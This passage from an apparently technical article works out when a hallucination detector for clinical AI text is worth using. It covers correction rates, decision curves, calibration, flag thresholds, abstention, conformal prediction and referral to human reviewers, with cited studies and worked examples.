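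The table omits handling time because it can vary by far more than a few percentage points. Comparing two lines of a draft might take 30 seconds, but phoning a patient about amiodarone could take ten minutes. If every flag took ten minutes, the 135 flags would use 1,350 minutes to prevent harm worth 660 minutes. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives 10–20 minutes as the typical time to inspect one warning from a program that scans code for bugs. When inspection takes that long, removing false flags becomes much more valuable, and the best AI filters in that study removed 94–98% of false warnings.

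### A better detector or a higher correction rate

Raising sensitivity by one point is worth $0.01\,p[H(c-u')-r]$, and raising the correction rate by one point is worth $0.01\,pH\,Se$. Sensitivity is therefore worth less when the correction rate is lower, and if people repair flagged errors less often than unflagged ones, a more sensitive detector makes things worse.

A perfect detector would flag all 50 errors and nothing else, but it wouldn't help much if the correction rate were low. At $c=0.25$, people would repair 12.5 errors on average, fewer than the 15 they repair with no detector. At $c=0.6$, the perfect detector would be worth 850 minutes, 325 more than the imperfect one. The clinic could get the same gain by keeping its imperfect detector and raising the correction rate to about 0.74.

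This should affect which product a hospital buys. For example, a probe might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 but give the doctor only a number, with a correction rate of 0.4. A source-checking detector might have a sensitivity of only 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 but display the relevant pharmacy record, which raises the correction rate to 0.7. With the other inputs as before, the probe is worth about 150 minutes per 1,000 drafts and the source checker about 620. These rates are made up, but the source checker's advantage is plausible because it helps the doctor find the right answer.

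Research on predicting which patients need extra care supports the same conclusion. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated a Stanford Hospital programme that flags patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss what care they would want. The hospital's general medicine service admitted about 9.4 patients a day, and a palliative care nurse's chart reviews suggested that 29% of them, or about 2.7 a day, were suitable for the conversation. If staff have time for only one conversation a day, they can reach little more than a third of these patients, even with perfect flags. The researchers concluded that an outpatient service for patients the ward had missed would probably do more good than extra capacity on the ward.

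A more accurate detector can still be worth more when staff can act on only a fixed number of flags, because more of those flags will be worth acting on. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a study of hospital readmissions, two models sent roughly the same number of patients to a care provider, but the model with an AUROC of 0.85 produced significantly higher net savings than the one with 0.73. Fewer false flags may also raise the correction rate, since people respond less to warnings as unhelpful ones accumulate. The table above leaves out that effect because it changes one input at a time.

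### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers already have a standard way to value a prediction, and it will probably appear in studies of hallucination detectors. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold probability, $t$, shows how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. The formula for net benefit is

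$$NB=p\,Se-(1-p)(1-Sp)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical test for high-grade prostate cancer with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in men of whom 10% have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is $0.04-0.09/9=0.03$, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for giving everyone a biopsy and giving no one a biopsy. The strategy with the highest curve at a given threshold is the best one at that threshold.

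Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, puts the comparisons in more familiar terms. A test is better than treating nobody when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody when the rate of disease among those it doesn't flag is below the threshold. In the example of 1,000 drafts, 40 of the 135 flagged drafts contain an error, which gives a positive predictive value of about 30%. Of the 865 unflagged drafts, 10 contain an error, or about 1.2%. A decision curve would therefore favour the detector at any threshold between 1.2% and 30%.

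It would do so even at a correction rate of 0.25, when the detector leaves more errors in the notes than having no detector at all. The correction rate doesn't appear in net benefit. Nor does the unaided catch rate. In fact, net benefit is a special case of the value formula. Setting $c=1$, $u=u'=0$ and $w=0$ gives

$$V=p\,Se(H-r)-(1-p)(1-Sp)\,r$$

Dividing by $H-r$ and writing $t$ for $r/H$ turns this into the formula for net benefit. So net benefit gives the value of a detector if people repair every flagged error and would have found none of them on their own. Under those assumptions, the inputs above give a value of 2,265 minutes per 1,000 drafts. The value formula gives 525 minutes at $c=0.6$ and a loss of 315 minutes at $c=0.25$.

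Vickers and Elkin left these terms out because they wanted a method that needs only the data used to test the model, and correction rates require a separate study. Vickers and colleagues explain that the effect of treatment is "implicit" in the threshold. If a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, it is worth taking for patients whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the threshold falls to 5%.

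This works well for a drug, because a patient who never takes it gets neither the benefit nor the side effect. A flag is different, because the clinician spends time checking it even when the check doesn't lead to a correct repair. A threshold can allow for that only if whoever chooses it knows the correction rate.

Even for drugs, it matters whether treatment follows the prediction. *Cost-effectiveness of applying high-sensitivity troponin I to a score for cardiovascular risk* found that the blood test's cost-effectiveness depended heavily on how likely eligible patients were to receive preventive medication. Most earlier studies lacked data on this and assumed that all eligible patients received it. Jung and colleagues make the same assumption in their "best case", but use it as a baseline to measure how much practical obstacles reduce the benefit.

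Other versions of net benefit deal with part of the problem. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate it for cases where staff lack the resources to act on every flag. An older version, in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, is better suited to a flag-only detector. It subtracts the treatment rate, weighted by the harm of treatment, from the actual fall in the rate of bad events. For the 1,000 drafts at $c=0.6$, uncorrected errors fall from 35 to 24, a drop of 0.011 per draft. Flags on 13.5% of drafts, each weighted at a sixtieth of an error, reduce that by 0.00225. This leaves 0.00875 errors per draft, or the same 525 minutes per 1,000 drafts.

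A detector with a low positive predictive value can still be worth using if the harm is great and the response is cheap. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic evaluation of a model for predicting suicide attempts in US primary care. At a specificity of 95%, a positive predictive value of 0.8% was enough to justify safety planning and telephone calls. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7%.

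### What published cost studies have measured

In the most detailed recent cost study of AI error detection, AI checked radiology reports written by people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, ran three systems on 1,000 real reports. The simplest asked OpenAI's o3 model to find errors and rule out false alarms in a single prompt. It flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 contained a real error. The most elaborate used a small model to remove headers and other clutter, then had o3 list possible errors and recheck them in separate steps. It flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained a real error. The share of flagged reports with a real error (the positive predictive value) therefore rose from 6% to 16%.

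The researchers priced a radiologist's time at $284 an hour, or $4.74 for a flag that takes a minute to review. At that price, finding one real error costs about $77 with the simple system and $30 with the elaborate one. Nearly all of that cost is the radiologist's time, since running the elaborate system costs only $5.57 per 1,000 reports. Using a cheaper model therefore raises the total cost. Replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini lowered the positive predictive value to 8%, which implies about 60 more flags and $280 of extra review, while saving at most $5.57.

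The labour saving is less certain than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues point out that the flags that remain under the elaborate system are harder to judge, because the easy false alarms are gone. If each flag takes more than 2.2 times as long to review, the saving disappears.

They also didn't measure how many errors anyone corrected, so their analysis can show that one system is cheaper than another, but not that either is worth having. A rough estimate is possible because these were finished reports, and the normal process had already missed the 14 errors. If radiologists repaired 60% of them, each extra repair would cost about $50, which seems cheap for a tumour reported on the wrong side but expensive for a slip that no reader would act on. Kim and colleagues would like to run the system before a report is signed. Radiologists would catch some of the errors anyway at that stage,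 so each extra repair would cost more.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report far better accuracy in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Alibaba's Qwen3 checked 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, 4.6% of which contained an error. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and its positive predictive value was 90%. With the catch and correction rates from the worked example, a detector this accurate would produce one extra repair for about every four flags, instead of every twelve. At a correction rate of 0.25, using it would still be worse than having no detector.

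The two studies differ partly in what they count as an error. Wang and colleagues include typing mistakes, misnumbered findings and ambiguous punctuation, while Kim and colleagues count a flag on a typing mistake as a false positive. Wang's detector may well be much better, but the average error it finds is probably less harmful, so a calculation of its value should use a lower $H$.

Comparisons between AI and human readers often leave out the cost of handling flags. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a study by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 checked a report for $0.03, while the fastest human reader took 25 seconds and cost $0.42. The AI is 14 times cheaper on those figures, but reviewing the 88 flags from Kim and colleagues' best system also costs about $0.42 per report when spread over all 1,000 reports. The two costs match partly because the pay rates differ,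 with the human reader in Gertz's study costing only about $60 an hour. Reviewing the flags would take 88 minutes, about a fifth of the seven hours needed to read every report at that reader's speed.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives some idea of how often checking does damage. In that study, an AI verifier checked AI-written answers about European heart guidelines. Human auditors found that 235 of its 606 flags were false, and they recorded 44 cases in which a correction did harm, or 7% of all flags. If the harm came only from false flags, the rate among those would be about 19%, enough to wipe out the benefit in the worked example if a spoiled statement is as harmful as an uncorrected error. Software made these corrections, and a doctor who knows the patient might make fewer bad ones.

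The researchers also tried a second AI judge on the same flags. It rejected 52% of the verifier's mistakes but confirmed only 79–85% of the true hallucinations. If the clinic in the worked example added a similar judge that kept 80% of the true flags, false flags would fall from 95 to about 46 and true flags from 40 to 32. The value would drop from 525 to about 390 minutes, because the lost repairs are worth more than the time saved. The judge would be worth adding if more than about 5% of false flags spoiled a correct statement, or if fewer false flags raised the correction rate from 0.60 to 0.67.

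## Calibrating the detector and choosing its threshold

A detector's sensitivity and specificity both depend on its threshold, although the calculations so far held them fixed. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false flags. To find the best threshold, it helps to consider whether flagging a single output would do more good than harm.

### When a single flag is worth raising

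Suppose an output has a probability $q$ of being wrong. If it is wrong, a flag changes the chance of a repair from $u'$, the rate at which readers catch unflagged errors, to the correction rate $c$. On average this prevents harm of $(c-u')H$. If the output is correct, the reader spoils it with probability $w$ and does harm $D$. Either way, someone spends $r$ on handling the flag. The flag is therefore worth raising when $q(c-u')H > r+(1-q)wD$, which rearranges to

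$$q>\frac{r+wD}{(c-u')H+wD}$$

Suppose a flag takes 2 minutes to handle, an uncorrected error does as much harm as losing 400 minutes, $u'=0.2$, and nobody changes a correct statement into a wrong one. The threshold is then $2/(0.4\times400)=0.0125$ at $c=0.6$ and $2/(0.05\times400)=0.10$ at $c=0.25$.

A detector should flag less often when its readers respond less, because each flag still takes them two minutes but prevents only an eighth as much harm. If $c$ is no higher than $u'$, no flag is worth raising.

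Spoiled statements raise the threshold a lot. If readers spoil one in twenty of the correct statements the detector flags, and each spoiled statement does as much harm as an uncorrected error, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 12% at $c=0.6$ and from 10% to 55% at $c=0.25$.

The rule only determines which outputs to flag once the detector is running. Deciding whether to run it at all requires the full value formula, which also includes the errors readers stop catching because they rely on the detector.

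### Giving serious errors a lower threshold

$H$ varies so much between errors that a single threshold makes little sense. With $c=0.6$ and $w=0$, the rule amounts to flagging any output whose expected harm, $qH$, is more than 5 minutes. The harms in this table are invented.

| Possible error | Harm if uncorrected, in minutes | Flag when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 400 | 1.25% |
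| Wrong smoking status | 40 | 12.5% |
| Citation that nobody can find | 10 | 50% |

A detector with a single 10% threshold for all errors would not flag a 5% chance of a wrong drug, where the expected harm is 20 minutes, but would flag a 20% chance of a bad citation, where it is 2 minutes.

Bad citations can account for most of a hallucination rate. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a protocol that doesn't exist. Most of the others had citations that the researchers couldn't verify. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100% across models, while the share with a clinically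 serious one ranged only from 10% to 16%. A hospital that chose a model by its overall rate would therefore mostly be comparing how often the models gave bad citations.

The sevenfold gap depends on which errors count as serious, and it ranged from about twofold to eightfold under the other definitions Allaf and Ozcan tried. Their 100 questions were also a stress test, since 45 of them mentioned something invented, and those 45 accounted for 60 of the 65 answers with serious errors. On the ordinary questions, 1.8% of answers had serious errors. Serious errors can also make up a much larger share of hallucinations. Clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' scribe notes as serious.

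A detector needs some automatic way of estimating severity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) scores text for phrases that could lead to harm if a patient acted on them, giving more weight to a change of dose than to a mere mention of a drug. The score doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so correct advice about insulin can score as high as wrong advice. Doshi tested it mainly on small, old models and didn't compare the scores with clinicians' judgements. Still, a score like this could provide a rough $H$ to use with the detector's $q$.

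### Checking and correcting the stated probabilities

The rule also requires an accurate $q$, so the detector has to be calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match the actual error rates at every level of risk. To check this, reviewers find the errors in a sample of outputs, group the outputs by stated risk, and compare each group's stated risk with its actual error rate in a reliability table. The table below is an invented example for 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error.

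| Stated risk | Drafts | Errors predicted | Errors found | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 7 | 1% |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 10 | 5% |
| 40% | 70 | 28 | 14 | 20% |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 19 | 63% |

The detector predicts 99 errors, about twice the actual number. Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of outputs in each row. For this table it is 0.049.

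The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. A draft with a stated risk of 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is wrong and 0.81 if it is correct. Lower scores are better. This detector scores 0.042, while giving every draft a 5% risk would score 0.0475. Brier scores tend to be low when errors are rare, so it is more useful to compare the detector's score with that baseline than to judge it alone.

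This detector's AUROC is 0.86. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. A detector can therefore rank outputs well and still give the wrong probabilities. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers questions about medical images. One method was among the best at ranking errors for 11 of the 12 models but among the worst calibrated for several of them.

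Recalibration replaces each stated risk with a corrected one. The simplest method is to read the correction off the table, so that 15% becomes 5%. With more data, developers usually fit a smooth curve, such as

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ are chosen to match the errors found in the sample. Changing $a$ moves all the risks up or down, and changing $b$ spreads them out or draws them together. Applying the corrections from the table lowers the Brier score from 0.042 to 0.035. The AUROC stays at 0.86 because the order of the drafts doesn't change.

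Recalibration can still change which drafts are flagged. At $c=0.25$, where the threshold is 10%, the detector would flag 300 drafts using the uncorrected risks and 100 using the corrected ones. The extra 200 flags would take 400 minutes to handle and prevent harm worth only 200 minutes.

At $c=0.6$, the corrected risks do justify flagging all 300 drafts, and the same 200 flags gain 1,200 minutes. This assumes that readers respond as well to three times as many flags, and alert fatigue makes that doubtful. If the extra flags lowered the correction rate from 0.6 to below about 0.53, the clinic would do better flagging only 100 drafts. The threshold depends on the correction rate and affects it, so a clinic has to measure the rate again after changing the threshold.

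Recalibration also cannot separate outputs that the detector scores alike. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested methods for improving the stated confidence of two small models on medical image questions. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard questions that need multi-step reasoning, no method distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

Recalibrating the high risks accurately also requires many observed errors. The table's last row has 19 errors in 30 drafts, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

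### What prevalence does to a detector

A detector can go out of calibration just because it is used on text with fewer errors. The next table applies a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 to Basu and colleagues' physician-written cases (66% hazards), to their real patient messages (6%) and to text with a prevalence of 1%.

| Prevalence | True flags per 1,000 outputs | False flags per 1,000 outputs | Positive predictive value |
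|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 594 | 34 | 95% |
| 6% | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

At 1% prevalence, the detector raises 11 false flags for every true one. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only from 8% to 9%. To get back to 36%, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

The stated risks shift too. If prevalence changes from $p$ to $p'$ but errors and correct outputs otherwise look the same, the corrected risk is given by

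$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

An output with a 90% risk among the physician-written cases has a 23% risk at 6% prevalence and a 4.5% risk at 1%. At $c=0.25$ the threshold is 10%, so the output would be worth flagging among the physician-written cases and at 6% prevalence, but not at 1%.

Developers often insert artificial errors into the reports they use to test error detectors. Kim and colleagues criticise this practice because it inflates the prevalence of errors, which can greatly overstate the positive predictive value. In their own study, which priced radiologists' time, they used archived reports with no inserted errors and tried to remove false flags with a separate verification step.

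| System | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt finds errors and rules out false alarms | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| The same, after a small model removes clutter | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Clutter removed, then separate prompts to find errors and to verify them | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

Raising a threshold removes true flags along with false ones. The verification step halved the false flags without losing any true ones by rechecking each suspected contradiction in the context of the whole report. In one example, a report described no masses in the pelvis but metastases in the pelvic bones. The simpler systems flagged this as a contradiction, but the verifier did not, because the two sentences were about different parts of the body.

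The gain is less certain in two other collections of chest X-ray reports. The positive predictive value rose from 7.4% to 13.3% in one and from 8.3% to 10.5% in the other, but each collection yielded only two real errors and neither rise was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues reviewed only the flagged reports, so the sensitivity of all three systems is unknown. Of 30 remaining false flags they examined, 16 were for acceptable wording and 13 were for supposed contradictions without good grounds.

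A positive predictive value of 16% still means that about five in six flags are false. The threshold rule determines whether that is good enough. With the costs used above, the average flag would be worth raising even at $c=0.25$ if it came from the best system, but only at $c=0.6$ if it came from the simplest.

### Epic's sepsis model at new hospitals

Sensitivity and specificity can also change when a detector is used in a new setting. The best-known example in medicine is a model from Epic, the records company, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its history shows that a detector can perform worse in a hospital's test than in its developer's. Its error rates don't carry over to AI-written text, however, because it makes predictions about patients.

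Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At that threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across sites. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital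 factors*.

The new site probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Michigan team also changed the test. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after the clinician intervened. A test of a hallucination detector could have the same problem. If the known errors in the test are the ones that clinicians corrected, the test measures how well the detector finds errors that people already catch.

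Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92, up from 0.65–0.84 for the first version at the same sites. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

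The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The positive predictive value was 13% at Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common in the Michigan sample, which should have raised Michigan's value. The reason was specificity, which was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. A hospital that copies another's threshold could easily get several times as many false alerts as it expects.

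### How well calibrated medical language models are

The detector that needs the fewest resources is the model that wrote the answer. A program prompts it for a confidence score and treats 90% confidence as a 10% risk of error.

On medical exam questions, the better models' self-reported confidence is fairly well calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. The error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

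The best models may be better calibrated than those figures suggest. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of roughly 0.02–0.05 by chance, depending on how its answers were spread over the confidence bands.

That calibration can fail when the questions change. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) tested five models on 500 questions. GPT-5 stated an average confidence of 81% and answered 83% correctly, while the small Mistral 7B stated 99% and answered 50% correctly. The researchers then replaced each correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, with average confidence still at 69%.

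This test is a little unfair, since a question can contain enough information even when none of the options is right. But a scribe or chart summariser will often face a question that its sources don't answer, and good calibration on ordinary exam questions doesn't show that its confidence will fall then. Telling the models that clinical details might be missing hardly changed their confidence either.

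Some newer models return a probability for each option directly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them on 1,273 questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate was 1.7% for the best model, JEV 1.13, and 10.8% for the worst, Solar Decide. Both rates are above the 1.25% threshold from the first example, so where readers respond well and errors are very harmful, a clinic couldn't withhold the flag just because an answer's probability was at least 90%. Solar Decide's rate is also above the 10% threshold.

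Easier tasks give much better results. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B labelled the findings in written CT reports with a calibration error of only 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.992. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna on rheumatology cases. Larger models aren't always better calibrated. GPT-5 did better than its smaller versions in Boie and colleagues' study, but *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models were only more accurate, not better calibrated, on medical image questions.

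As models improve, their calibration becomes harder to check because they make fewer errors. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna got too few exam questions wrong for the researchers to calculate an AUROC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5's stated confidence, but that figure comes from 108 trials in which GPT-5 made only about six errors. A hospital would have to check about a thousand answers with a true error risk of 1% to find even ten errors.

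## Deciding when to withhold an answer or refer it to a person

When an output's risk is above the threshold, the software can withhold the output, refer the case to a person or send it to a stronger model for a second check, rather than only show a warning. The choice largely determines who does the extra work.

| Response | Who does the work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible warning | The reader, who still has the draft | Time for every flag, and any error the reader leaves in place |
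| Withheld answer | Whoever needed the answer and now has to find it elsewhere | The correct answers that the software withholds along with the wrong ones |
| Referral to a person | A colleague or a dedicated reviewer | Staff time and waiting |
| Second check by a stronger model | Software | Computation, and errors that both models make |

A warning is the easiest response to set up, but it helps only if the reader acts on it. Withholding an answer always stops the error, but it usually removes correct answers too. Liu's abstention rule, for example, withheld more right answers than wrong ones. If the software withholds a scribe's sentence about amiodarone, it should put a line such as "blood pressure medicine not confirmed" in its place so that the doctor notices the gap.

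### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $k$ for a withheld answer. An answer with a probability $q$ of being wrong has an average penalty of $q$, so the system should withhold it when $q>k$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of confidence, which is to withhold when the most likely answer has a probability of $1-k$ or less.

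Suppose finding the answer elsewhere takes 12 minutes and a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 60 minutes. Then $k=12/60=0.2$, and the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 400 minutes, $k$ falls to 0.03 and the system has to be 97% sure.

The rule doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. At $k=0.2$, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system gives an answer whether its probability is 88% or 96%. The probabilities must be accurate near the threshold, but according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), they are impossible to know exactly in practice. Recalibrated risks are the usual substitute.

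### Reading a risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and withholds others. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold for withholding changes. The table gives five points on an invented curve for a model that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and withholds the riskiest cases first.

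| Cases withheld | Coverage | Errors among the answers | Risk | Error rate in the latest group withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 100 | 90% | 62 | 6.9% | 38% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 22% |
| 400 | 60% | 16 | 2.7% | 12% |
| 600 | 40% | 5 | 1.3% | 5.5% |

A hospital that will accept an error rate of 5% can let the model answer 80% of cases. If the model withheld answers at random, the error rate among the answers it gave would stay at 10%, so how steeply the actual rate falls as the model withholds more answers shows how well the detector ranks errors.

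Chow's rule applies to the last column. At $k=0.2$, the hospital should withhold only the first 200 cases, because only 12% of the next group are wrong. Withholding that group too would lower the risk to 2.7%, but it would remove 176 right answers to stop 24 wrong ones.

Real curves can be less favourable. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's exam answers by their detector's score, the 30% rated safest were more than 96% accurate. In the 40% rated riskiest, accuracy was still 70–87%, depending on the band. Withholding any of those bands would withhold at least two right answers for every wrong one.

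### What a conformal guarantee covers

A hospital might want some assurance about future cases as well as a curve describing past ones. Conformal prediction provides this by setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical exam questions. They set aside 30% of the questions and recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option in each. One of their two methods finds the cutoff that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new question, every option at or above the cutoff goes into a "prediction set", which contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

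Suppose the cutoff is 15%. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 80%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the set contains one option. If it gives them 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%, the set contains two. A system can answer when the set contains exactly one option and withhold the answer otherwise.

This doesn't guarantee that 90% of the answers it gives are right. Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions have a set with one option. The guarantee allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right answer, and if all 100 were among those 700, 14% of the answers given would be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the sets could contain the right answer for 92% of adults and only 60% of children if few patients were children.

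Conformal abstention calibrates the threshold directly against errors, for example so that no more than 4% of all cases end in a wrong answer. In the table above, that means withholding 200 of the 1,000 cases, which leaves 40 errors. The error rate among the 800 answers is still 5%.

Both methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A clinic that calibrates on routine visits and then opens an emergency service can't rely on the old guarantee. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Mehrtens and colleagues as evidence that these guarantees are weaker than they appear when clinical data change.

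### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every withheld case the same cost. A referral is more complicated, because a person then answers the case and may get it wrong. Let $e$ be the probability that the person makes an error on this case, $r$ the cost of their time and $H$ the harm an error does. Referral is worthwhile when

$$q>e+\frac{r}{H}$$

Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both the model's chance of error and the person's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a single model both to answer and to refer. Each training case must include the correct answer and the expert's answer. Ideally, training would minimise the total errors made by the model and the expert. That total changes in jumps, which standard training can't handle, so they used a smooth substitute and proved that minimising it leads to the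 best rule if the model is flexible enough.

The expert can also be a larger, more expensive model, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the approach to several experts, which suits a hospital that could send a case to a pharmacist or a cardiologist.

In the table above, 60 of the model's 100 errors fall in the riskiest 200 cases. If the model refers those 200 to reviewers, its answers to the other 800 still contain 40 errors. Reviewers who are 85% accurate add 30 errors, for a total of 70. Reviewers who are 65% accurate add 70, for a total of 110, which is more than the model makes alone. Referral reduces total errors only if the reviewers are more than 70% accurate, which is the model's own accuracy on those 200 cases.

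The number of cases worth referring depends on how much harm an error does relative to the time a review takes. If a review takes five minutes, reviewers are wrong 15% of the time and an error does as much harm as losing 400 minutes, the rule is to refer any case with a risk of error above about 16%. That includes the first hundred cases, where the model is wrong 38% of the time, and the second hundred, where it is wrong 22% of the time. If an error does only as much harm as losing 60 minutes, the threshold rises to about 23% and only the first hundred are worth referring.

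### When referrals exceed the staff

At five minutes each, 200 referrals take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. If reviewers are 85% accurate, each error avoided takes 33 minutes of work.

Suppose a hospital refers 200 of its 1,000 daily cases to two reviewers, who each work seven hours a day. At five minutes per case, they can review 168, so the queue grows by 32 a day. After 20 working days, 640 cases are waiting and a new referral takes nearly four days to be reviewed, by which time the patient may have gone home with the wrong prescription.

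The reviewers could clear all 200 by spending 4.2 minutes on each. But if hurrying lowered their accuracy from 85% to 80%, total errors would rise from 70 to 80.

Referring fewer cases does less damage. If the model refers only the riskiest 168 and answers the other 32, it gets about seven of those 32 wrong. The reviewers would have got about five wrong, so total errors rise only from 70 to 72.

Even that leaves no slack, and referrals tend to arrive in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and reviews that average five minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. Referring 134 cases a day would keep the two reviewers busy 80% of the time and raise the total number of errors to about 75, but the shorter waits are probably worth the extra errors if delays do harm.

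A designer can cap the share of cases that the referral rule sends to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this for software that sorts wildlife photographs, maximising accuracy while keeping referrals within the cap. They estimated that people would need about 3 hours a month to review 1% of the images, compared with 302 hours to check them all.

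### CoDoC in medical imaging

The best-known medical version of learning to defer is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. It works with a diagnostic AI that the hospital can't modify. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it typically needs a few hundred cases.

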